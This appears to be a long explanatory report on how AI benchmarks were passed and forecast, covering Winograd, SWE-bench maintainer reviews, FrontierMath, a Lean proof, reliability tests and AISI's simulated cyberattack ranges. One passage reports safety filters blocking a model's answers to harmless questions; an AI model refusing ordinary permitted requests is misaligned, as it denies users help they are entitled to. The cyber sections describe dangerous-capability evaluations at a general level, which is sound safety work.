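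The creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge believed that a program would need common sense to do well, such as knowing that large objects don't fit into small containers. They also expected such a program to be capable of intelligent behaviour more generally. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain why both expectations failed in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to create the challenge.

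For years, programs did little better than guessing. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions. Most entrants had written the facts needed for the published examples into their programs, which failed on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance score on the original 285 questions came in 2018, at 57.1%. The graduate student Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. People score about 95%.

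The successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on pronoun questions. The team that reached 90.1% had paid online workers to write roughly 44,000 of these questions.

Some of the original questions were easier than their authors intended. In the most widely used version, a program could answer 37 of the 273 questions by word association. One describes a tree crashing through a roof and asks which of the two needs to be repaired. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so simple association cannot explain a score of 90%. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments by Elazar and others, who found that accuracy dropped significantly after they tightened the scoring and corrected for clues in the questions and for knowledge picked up in training.

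Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was easy for people to do and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need to use knowledge of the world, as people do, to work out what a pronoun refers to, but language models learned to do it well from patterns in text. The questions also covered only part of common sense. Just one, for example, involved reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of question and learn nothing about understanding.

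That verdict concerned the models of 2019 to 2022. Later models do well on common-sense questions in many other forms. Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, includes a group of reasoning and language questions about everyday physics, cause and effect, implied meaning and events that never happened. On the original questions in this group, 18 recent models averaged 92% on those that all four human testers had answered correctly and 96% on those that three of the four had. These are strong scores, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models sometimes failed.

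The models still sometimes solve the familiar version of a puzzle and ignore a changed detail, or accept a false premise. These mistakes made up 8% of all wrong answers on the exam. So current models seem to have much of the ability that the Winograd questions were meant to detect, but the 2019 pass could not have shown this.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A coding benchmark runs automatic tests to check whether a repair works. The people who maintain a software project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and avoids causing problems elsewhere. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much these other concerns matter on SWE-bench Verified.

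METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, covering 95 of the 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The repairs came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 repairs, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that their projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's repairs, for example, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

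After this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

The maintainers rejected many of the repairs for poor style or for not meeting the project's standards, but some did not fix the fault and others broke unrelated code. Strictness about small details doesn't seem to explain the result, because the scores were still roughly half those from the automatic tests when METR counted as successful any repair that the maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

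METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to the models of late 2026. Maintainers' acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

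METR assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the automatic tests. This is doubtful because OpenAI found faulty tests in the same benchmark, although METR checked 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid repair. If the assumption is wrong, the true difference is smaller than 24 points. The finding that about half of the passing repairs were unacceptable does not depend on this assumption.

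Higher scores on SWE-bench Verified were therefore evidence that models were writing more code that worked, at least by the standard of the tests, but poor evidence of how many of a project's problems a model could solve without a person revising its code.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and nearly all remain unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

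In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so nobody could yet check o3's score on such problems.

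The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and OpenAI staff said they had not used it in developing o3. This did not reassure critics. The headline of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Gary Marcus on how OpenAI had presented o3. Marcus wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the problems even indirectly.

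The score also depended on the set-up. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, a better harness or a different selection of problems.

A later test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, provides some evidence against leaks. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of 48 research-level problems in two runs. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the problems, and Epoch AI had withheld the solutions to the other 20. The model solved three of the 28 (11%) and five of the 20 (25%). Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small effect.

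Scores have since risen close to the maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's Tier 4 results, which were below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI also corrected the test during this period. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and thought the true share could be as high as 10%. An AI-assisted review later flagged many more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

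The corrections explain little of the rise. The score went from below 10%, which is fewer than five problems solved, to 88%, which is at least 36. Even if those included all 12 corrected problems, at least 24 of the solved problems had not changed.

A more basic objection is that FrontierMath doesn't require proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that, to make marking easy, the test uses only problems whose answer is a number or another concrete expression. Much of a mathematician's work is proving that things are true, and a model might find the right number by spotting a pattern it could not justify.

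### Proofs that nobody had found before

AI has since proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades or longer, so no answer key existed to leak. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis places all of these points, apart from some well-understood ones, on a single line. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

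On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The communities confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

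Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check, which also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis, found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

This answers the objection to FrontierMath's format, because the result is a proof in which every step holds. It also avoids the problem METR found with code, that a program may pass its tests and still be faulty, because a proof that passes a sound checker is correct.

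A proof can be correct without giving people an explanation they can follow. Alpöge published no conventional paper. As of 22 November, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove.

The proof is also weak evidence of how often AI solves such problems, because it is one success, a mathematician worked on it with the model, and failed attempts at other problems rarely become public. Testing AI on a fixed list of open problems can measure the success rate. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes one such test, FrontierMath Erdős, which consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget.

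Mathematicians' use of AI is further evidence that the skill carries over to real work. Epoch AI found that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%. The rise in FrontierMath scores was therefore a sign of real mathematical ability, though the benchmark alone could not have shown that models could do research.

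### Right once and right every time

A model that can help prove a famous conjecture may still make mistakes on simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how consistently models get simple things right. It has 136 original questions, each with three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

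Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The result is 100% if all six attempts were right, 33% if five were, 7% if four were and zero otherwise. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

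| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

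The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. Further down the ranking, small differences on a single try became large when all 16 counted. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on all 16. About 4 of those points came from safety filters that blocked its answers to harmless questions.

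Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the models solve nearly every family of questions at least once. This is too generous, since a family counts as solved if any of the 16 answers is right. A model can fail one of a family's four questions every time and still get full credit.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have had such blind spots. Giving it four tries at each question raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it was mostly failing the same dozen or so questions each time. Across all the models, about half of the lost score came from questions that a model never got right. The other half came from questions it got right only sometimes, and asking again helps only with those.

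The exam does not show that the best models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each original question once, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions the researchers kept. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right each time, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Real human mistakes are probably less random than that, but it is still unrealistic to expect a perfect score from people.

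People and models differed most clearly in which kinds of questions were hard for them. In tests of a larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on images (84% right) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%). On the original questions in the final exam, the models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on images. Because the questions differed, the percentages are not directly comparable, but the order of the categories is.

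Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-out-of-16 score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on images.

Because of how the researchers selected the questions, these figures overstate how often models go wrong in ordinary use, but they show why a pass on a hard test is less informative about a model than about a person. An employer could safely assume that a good mathematician can count objects in a photograph, but could be wrong to assume the same of a model. In a long task, one simple error like a miscount may ruin the result.

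### The argument that no test could show general intelligence

Some sceptics think that benchmark scores are no evidence of general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that machines can never have it, because human intelligence comes from a system too complex to model mathematically.

Their argument relies on non-ergodic processes, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens in a single case over time. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 130 times the stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of the stake left. Someone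 who used the average to decide whether to play would be badly misled.

A model learns from examples, and the usual mathematical guarantees about its accuracy apply only if future cases come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life constantly produces situations outside that distribution. A benchmark is a fixed sample, so on their view even a perfect score cannot show how a model would perform when conditions change. They add that leaks, faulty questions and tuning for the test have made the scores unreliable.

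They accept that bad benchmarks do not prove machines incapable. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show the machines' limits, because models cannot handle sequences of text absent from their training data.

The mathematical results contradict that prediction. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed before November 2026, so Claude cannot have learned one from its training data. GPT-5 Pro also solved FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI had never received. The SWE-bench Pro scores the paper used as evidence were also out of date, because they came from the benchmark's launch, before scores rose.

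Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, while their main argument is about open-ended settings such as conversation and practical work. A proof in Lean cannot refute that argument, but they would have to give up the broader claim that models fail on anything absent from their training data.

Even in open-ended settings, a model may do well on unfamiliar cases without a theorem that guarantees it, so the lack of a guarantee does not show that success is impossible. The argument also depends on the assumption that a machine must model the whole system behind human intelligence to match what people do. The Winograd Schema Challenge was based on a similar assumption about pronouns, and language models passed it in a different way.

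## Could the sudden passes have been forecast?

Forecasters could usually predict that scores on a long-failed test would rise, and sometimes roughly what the best score would be a year later. They were much worse at predicting when a model would pass, especially while every model still scored near zero. Statistical methods have done somewhat better, but they also work best after scores have started to rise.

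### The MATH benchmark

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions. Their best model got 6.9% right. They also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

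Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 has. They concluded that progress would probably require new algorithms. They also found that having models write out a solution before answering lowered accuracy.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the creators of MATH, paid for forecasts of the best score on the test as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts were so high.

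On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google released results for a model called Minerva, which scored 50.3%. This was far above the range the forecasters had considered likely. If Google had waited one more day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The researchers showed Minerva four worked solutions before each problem so that it would write out its own reasoning. They had it solve each problem 64 times and took the most common answer.

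| Model and method | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| Minerva, 8 billion parameters, one attempt | 14.1% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, one attempt | 33.6% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that increasing model size alone would achieve little. PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still scored below 10%, while the smallest Minerva model scored higher with only 8 billion parameters. If they made a mistake, it was giving readers the impression that the new methods were a long way off. The Hypermind forecasters could not have known about those methods either, because the papers on PaLM, on prompting with worked reasoning and on taking the most common answer all came out in 2022.

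The next forecast was much more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). He had reasoned through the likely improvements, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and most of them happened. Forecasting was also much easier this time, because the best model was already in the middle of the scale and researchers knew which methods worked.

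Even this result depended on which set-ups the rules allowed, and people who forecast test scores have to predict that too. The paper behind the 69.6% contained a stronger method, which Steinhardt excluded because it used training data that the rules didn't allow. Soon after the forecast closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, but the rules also excluded calculators.

### Later forecasts, too low and too high

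A larger tournament in 2022 produced similar errors. It included experts on AI and other risks, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting all kinds of events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts had given the eventual MATH result a 21.4% chance, and superforecasters 9.3%. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all 38 questions settled so far, including some on subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that simply extended the current trend.

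Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
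| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because its accurate median came from combining forecasts that were much too low with others that were slightly too high. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% while the survey was still open. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this score already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025, a year early. People who answered after the announcement tended to predict scores that were slightly too high.

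On Cybench, forecasters underestimated progress by 20 points. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The survey also gave forecasters an outdated starting score. As AI Digest later acknowledged, a US government institute had already measured o1 at 45%.

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, with a median forecast of 88%. Some argued that companies were working hard on this benchmark and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Both points were reasonable, but faulty tasks in the test limited the achievable score to about 84%.

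*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, was further off. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that its measurable predictions as a whole had come true at about 65% of the expected pace.

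The same person can err in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. For 2026 she predicted that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would rise from just under 5 hours to 24. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that a model completes 50% of the time. Her forecast implied a doubling about every five months, and by early March she considered it clearly too low. She estimated in the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI was reaching the milestones on her list 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

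Forecasters did better when they gave a range. Respondents to the 2025 survey could add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained it, although fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable one.

### Measures that move before the pass rate

Some measures can reveal progress while the pass rate is still near zero. One is partial credit, which records how far a model got. Take again a 32-step task that a single mistake ruins. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the average number of steps it completes before a mistake is:

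average steps = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

This gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

The average more than doubles between the first two rows, while the share of finished attempts rises by only 3 points. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), charts this kind of average for a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The chart is useful for comparing models, but not for predicting when one will finish the attack. If one step is much harder than the others, the average can stop rising just before that step, and we can't tell from it when a model will get past.

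The history of MATH shows that a finer measure may not help much. Its problems are graded by difficulty, and the early models solved up to 15% of the easiest ones. That showed some mathematical ability, but it gave no indication of a score of 50% fifteen months later.

Another approach is to let a model try each task many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is:

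pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will nearly always fail on a single try, but it has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 63% chance in 1,000. Researchers can therefore use repeated tries to measure improvements in its success rate long before they affect the ordinary score. This works best when the answers are hard to guess. If the answers are short numbers, a model may eventually guess the right one without being able to solve the problem.

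On SWE-bench Verified, a score from repeated attempts anticipated later scores from single attempts. In December 2024 OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, which AI Digest excluded from its survey because the score counted the best of five attempts. By the spring of 2025, models were scoring 70% with one attempt. The gap could easily have been longer, since a success in five tries shows that a model can find a solution but not how soon developers will make it do so reliably.

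A third measure is pre-training loss, which falls smoothly as developers use more computation. A forecaster can predict a larger model's loss from smaller models, then estimate its benchmark score from that loss. The second step is less reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in its review of earlier work, describes the relation between loss and benchmark scores as noisy and different for each benchmark. If scores stay at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, as Du and colleagues found on MMLU, a forecaster who has seen only models with losses above that threshold has no upward trend to extrapolate.

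Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of training after pre-training. Zhang and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models straight from pre-training came close to the best scores for their amount of computation, but on the hardest MATH problems they fell far below them. Loss is therefore likely to predict scores on knowledge tests better than scores on reasoning tests.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

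A single benchmark covers only a small part of the range from weak models to strong ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and finds the values that best fit this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

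A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, so scores rise quickly once models' capability gets close to that level. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

This steady growth can produce a sudden pass. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4, and the best model starts at 2. With a gain of 0.55 units a year, the best score would be 2% at the start, then 14%, 60% and 93% over the next three years.

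The date of the pass depends on the test's difficulty, which is hard to estimate while every model is failing. If the difficulty were 3.3, the first score would be 0.5% instead of 2%. On a test of 100 questions, those scores differ by only one or two answers, but the higher difficulty would delay the pass by more than six months. Ho and colleagues think that, for this reason, their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, so it would tend to predict passes too late.

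One check of the forecasts used only the data available in September 2024 and extended the trend by a year. The result was slightly too low. The date was chosen on purpose as a hard case, because reasoning models appeared just afterwards and set every later record in the data. The small error is encouraging, but the forecast was of average capability across many tests, so its accuracy is little help in predicting when models will pass any one of them.

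The scale also fits time horizons well. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation on about 60% of the models whose time horizons METR had measured and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But they chose the models at random, so this tests whether the scale can estimate missing time horizons, not whether it can predict those of later models.

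The scale predicts scores less accurately when a company specialises. On SWE-bench Verified, its prediction was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which suggests that Anthropic had concentrated more on programming than Google had.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations with realistic noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations of steady progress, so a detection is a reason to look for other evidence.

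### Limits for a given amount of computation

Zhang and colleagues estimated the score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of training computation. They did this with capability boundaries, which are curves that about 98% of models should fall on or below. They fitted the curves to thousands of freely available models on six benchmarks, then tested each curve on models released in the following period.

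On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The exceptions were MATH's hardest problems and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, a test of following instructions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period they studied, while the attainable score on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who knew only such a model's size could not have predicted the change in mathematics.

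An error of 2 points can also mean that twice as many new models beat the boundary as expected, 4% instead of 2%. The measure counts how many models beat the boundary, but not by how much. A single model that leapt from 10% to 90% would barely change it, although a forecaster of sudden passes would want to know about that leap. Even a flat line, which does not vary with computation, had an average error of only 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve.

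The researchers tested their curves only within the range of computation they had seen. The results therefore support predictions about new models that are similar in size to earlier ones and built with similar methods. Most sudden passes on the hardest tests come from the most advanced models, which often use more computation, new methods or both.

### Time horizons for cyberattacks

AISI has tried to track how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, an ability that matters directly for safety. It gives models self-contained tasks, estimates how long an expert would need for each one, and calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time.

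In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

A rough calculation shows the size of the surprise. AISI expects Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings.

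| Doubling time | Time needed for 5.5 doublings | Expected date, counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 44 months | May 2029 |
| 4.7 months | 26 months | November 2027 |

By about the spring of 2026, roughly eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Each of these tasks takes experts at least eight hours.

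This comparison exaggerates the surprise if Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at these tasks, but starting from a better model would not remove the discrepancy. Even if the best model could already handle tasks four times as long, about 3.5 doublings would remain. At the faster rate, those would take 16 months, until January 2027.

Six tasks are also too few to show that the time horizon was now doubling every six weeks, and they may happen to suit AI models. If a model had an independent 80% chance of mastering each one, it would master all six about a quarter of the time. AISI timed experts on only a few of these long tasks and used estimates for the others, so the task lengths are uncertain.

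AISI fitted the trend to a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them would have kept the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that it is unclear whether the two new models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. From METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculates a similar doubling time of about 4 months, with or without Mythos Preview.

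The test conditions probably made the models look weaker than they were. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. GPT-5.5 had a perfect record on five of the six long tasks under this limit, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The trend was useful for tracking progress over several years, but the newest models became too capable for the test to measure soon after AISI revised its estimate.

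### Direction, level and date

The rise in scores was predictable. The Hypermind forecasters expected MATH scores to rise every year, and nearly everyone else who forecast benchmark scores also expected them to rise. But the Hypermind forecasters were wrong about the timing. They predicted 52% for 2025, and models reached that level three years earlier, in 2022.

Forecasts of scores a year ahead were most accurate when models already scored above the bottom of the scale and developers were improving known methods, as with MATH in 2023. They were least accurate just before a new method arrived. Nobody could have predicted from earlier scores when a new method would produce a pass, because that depended on when a research team would find the method and publish the result, and on how hard the test would be for a model that used it. For a test that every model still fails, a sensible forecast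 is a wide range of dates that includes the next few releases.

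## What happened when models passed tests of dangerous abilities?

In 2026, AI models completed three simulated cyberattacks that weaker models could not, and they solved the hardest one the first time testers used it. Leaked answers can't explain that result, and results on other hacking tests also suggest a real gain in ability. In biology, models were beating experts on written tests by 2025, but in a trial that year they made no clear difference to how many beginners completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

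### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable serious harm. AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. It first used questions in a chat window, then capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

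These puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that public challenges are unrealistic and rarely represent the defenders who monitor a network. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. In the early ranges, the designers planted a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal, and the model started with access to the network.

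The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit AISI uses to calculate cyber time horizons.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since three of Mythos Preview's attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven averaged only about 18. Opus 4.6 was therefore closer to Mythos Preview than the number of completed attacks suggests.

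The range was an easy target in some ways because it had no active defenders or defensive tools and didn't penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks when somebody directed it to and gave it access. But the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

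### A newer version of the same model

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the range. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but The Decoder reported that no other model had passed Cooling Tower.

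The newer checkpoint was probably better, but with so few attempts, the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap of three or more completions in either direction about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is somewhat stronger evidence, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 3% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

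AISI concluded that large gains do not always require a new model release. Both checkpoints had the same name, but one had failed Cooling Tower and the other could complete it. A test result therefore applies to the checkpoint tested, and a later version with the same name may perform differently.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

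The main difference between Zero Energy and the earlier ranges is that nobody planted a route through it. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find a way through a network that specialists had designed to be secure. If every model had failed, it might have been because no route existed.

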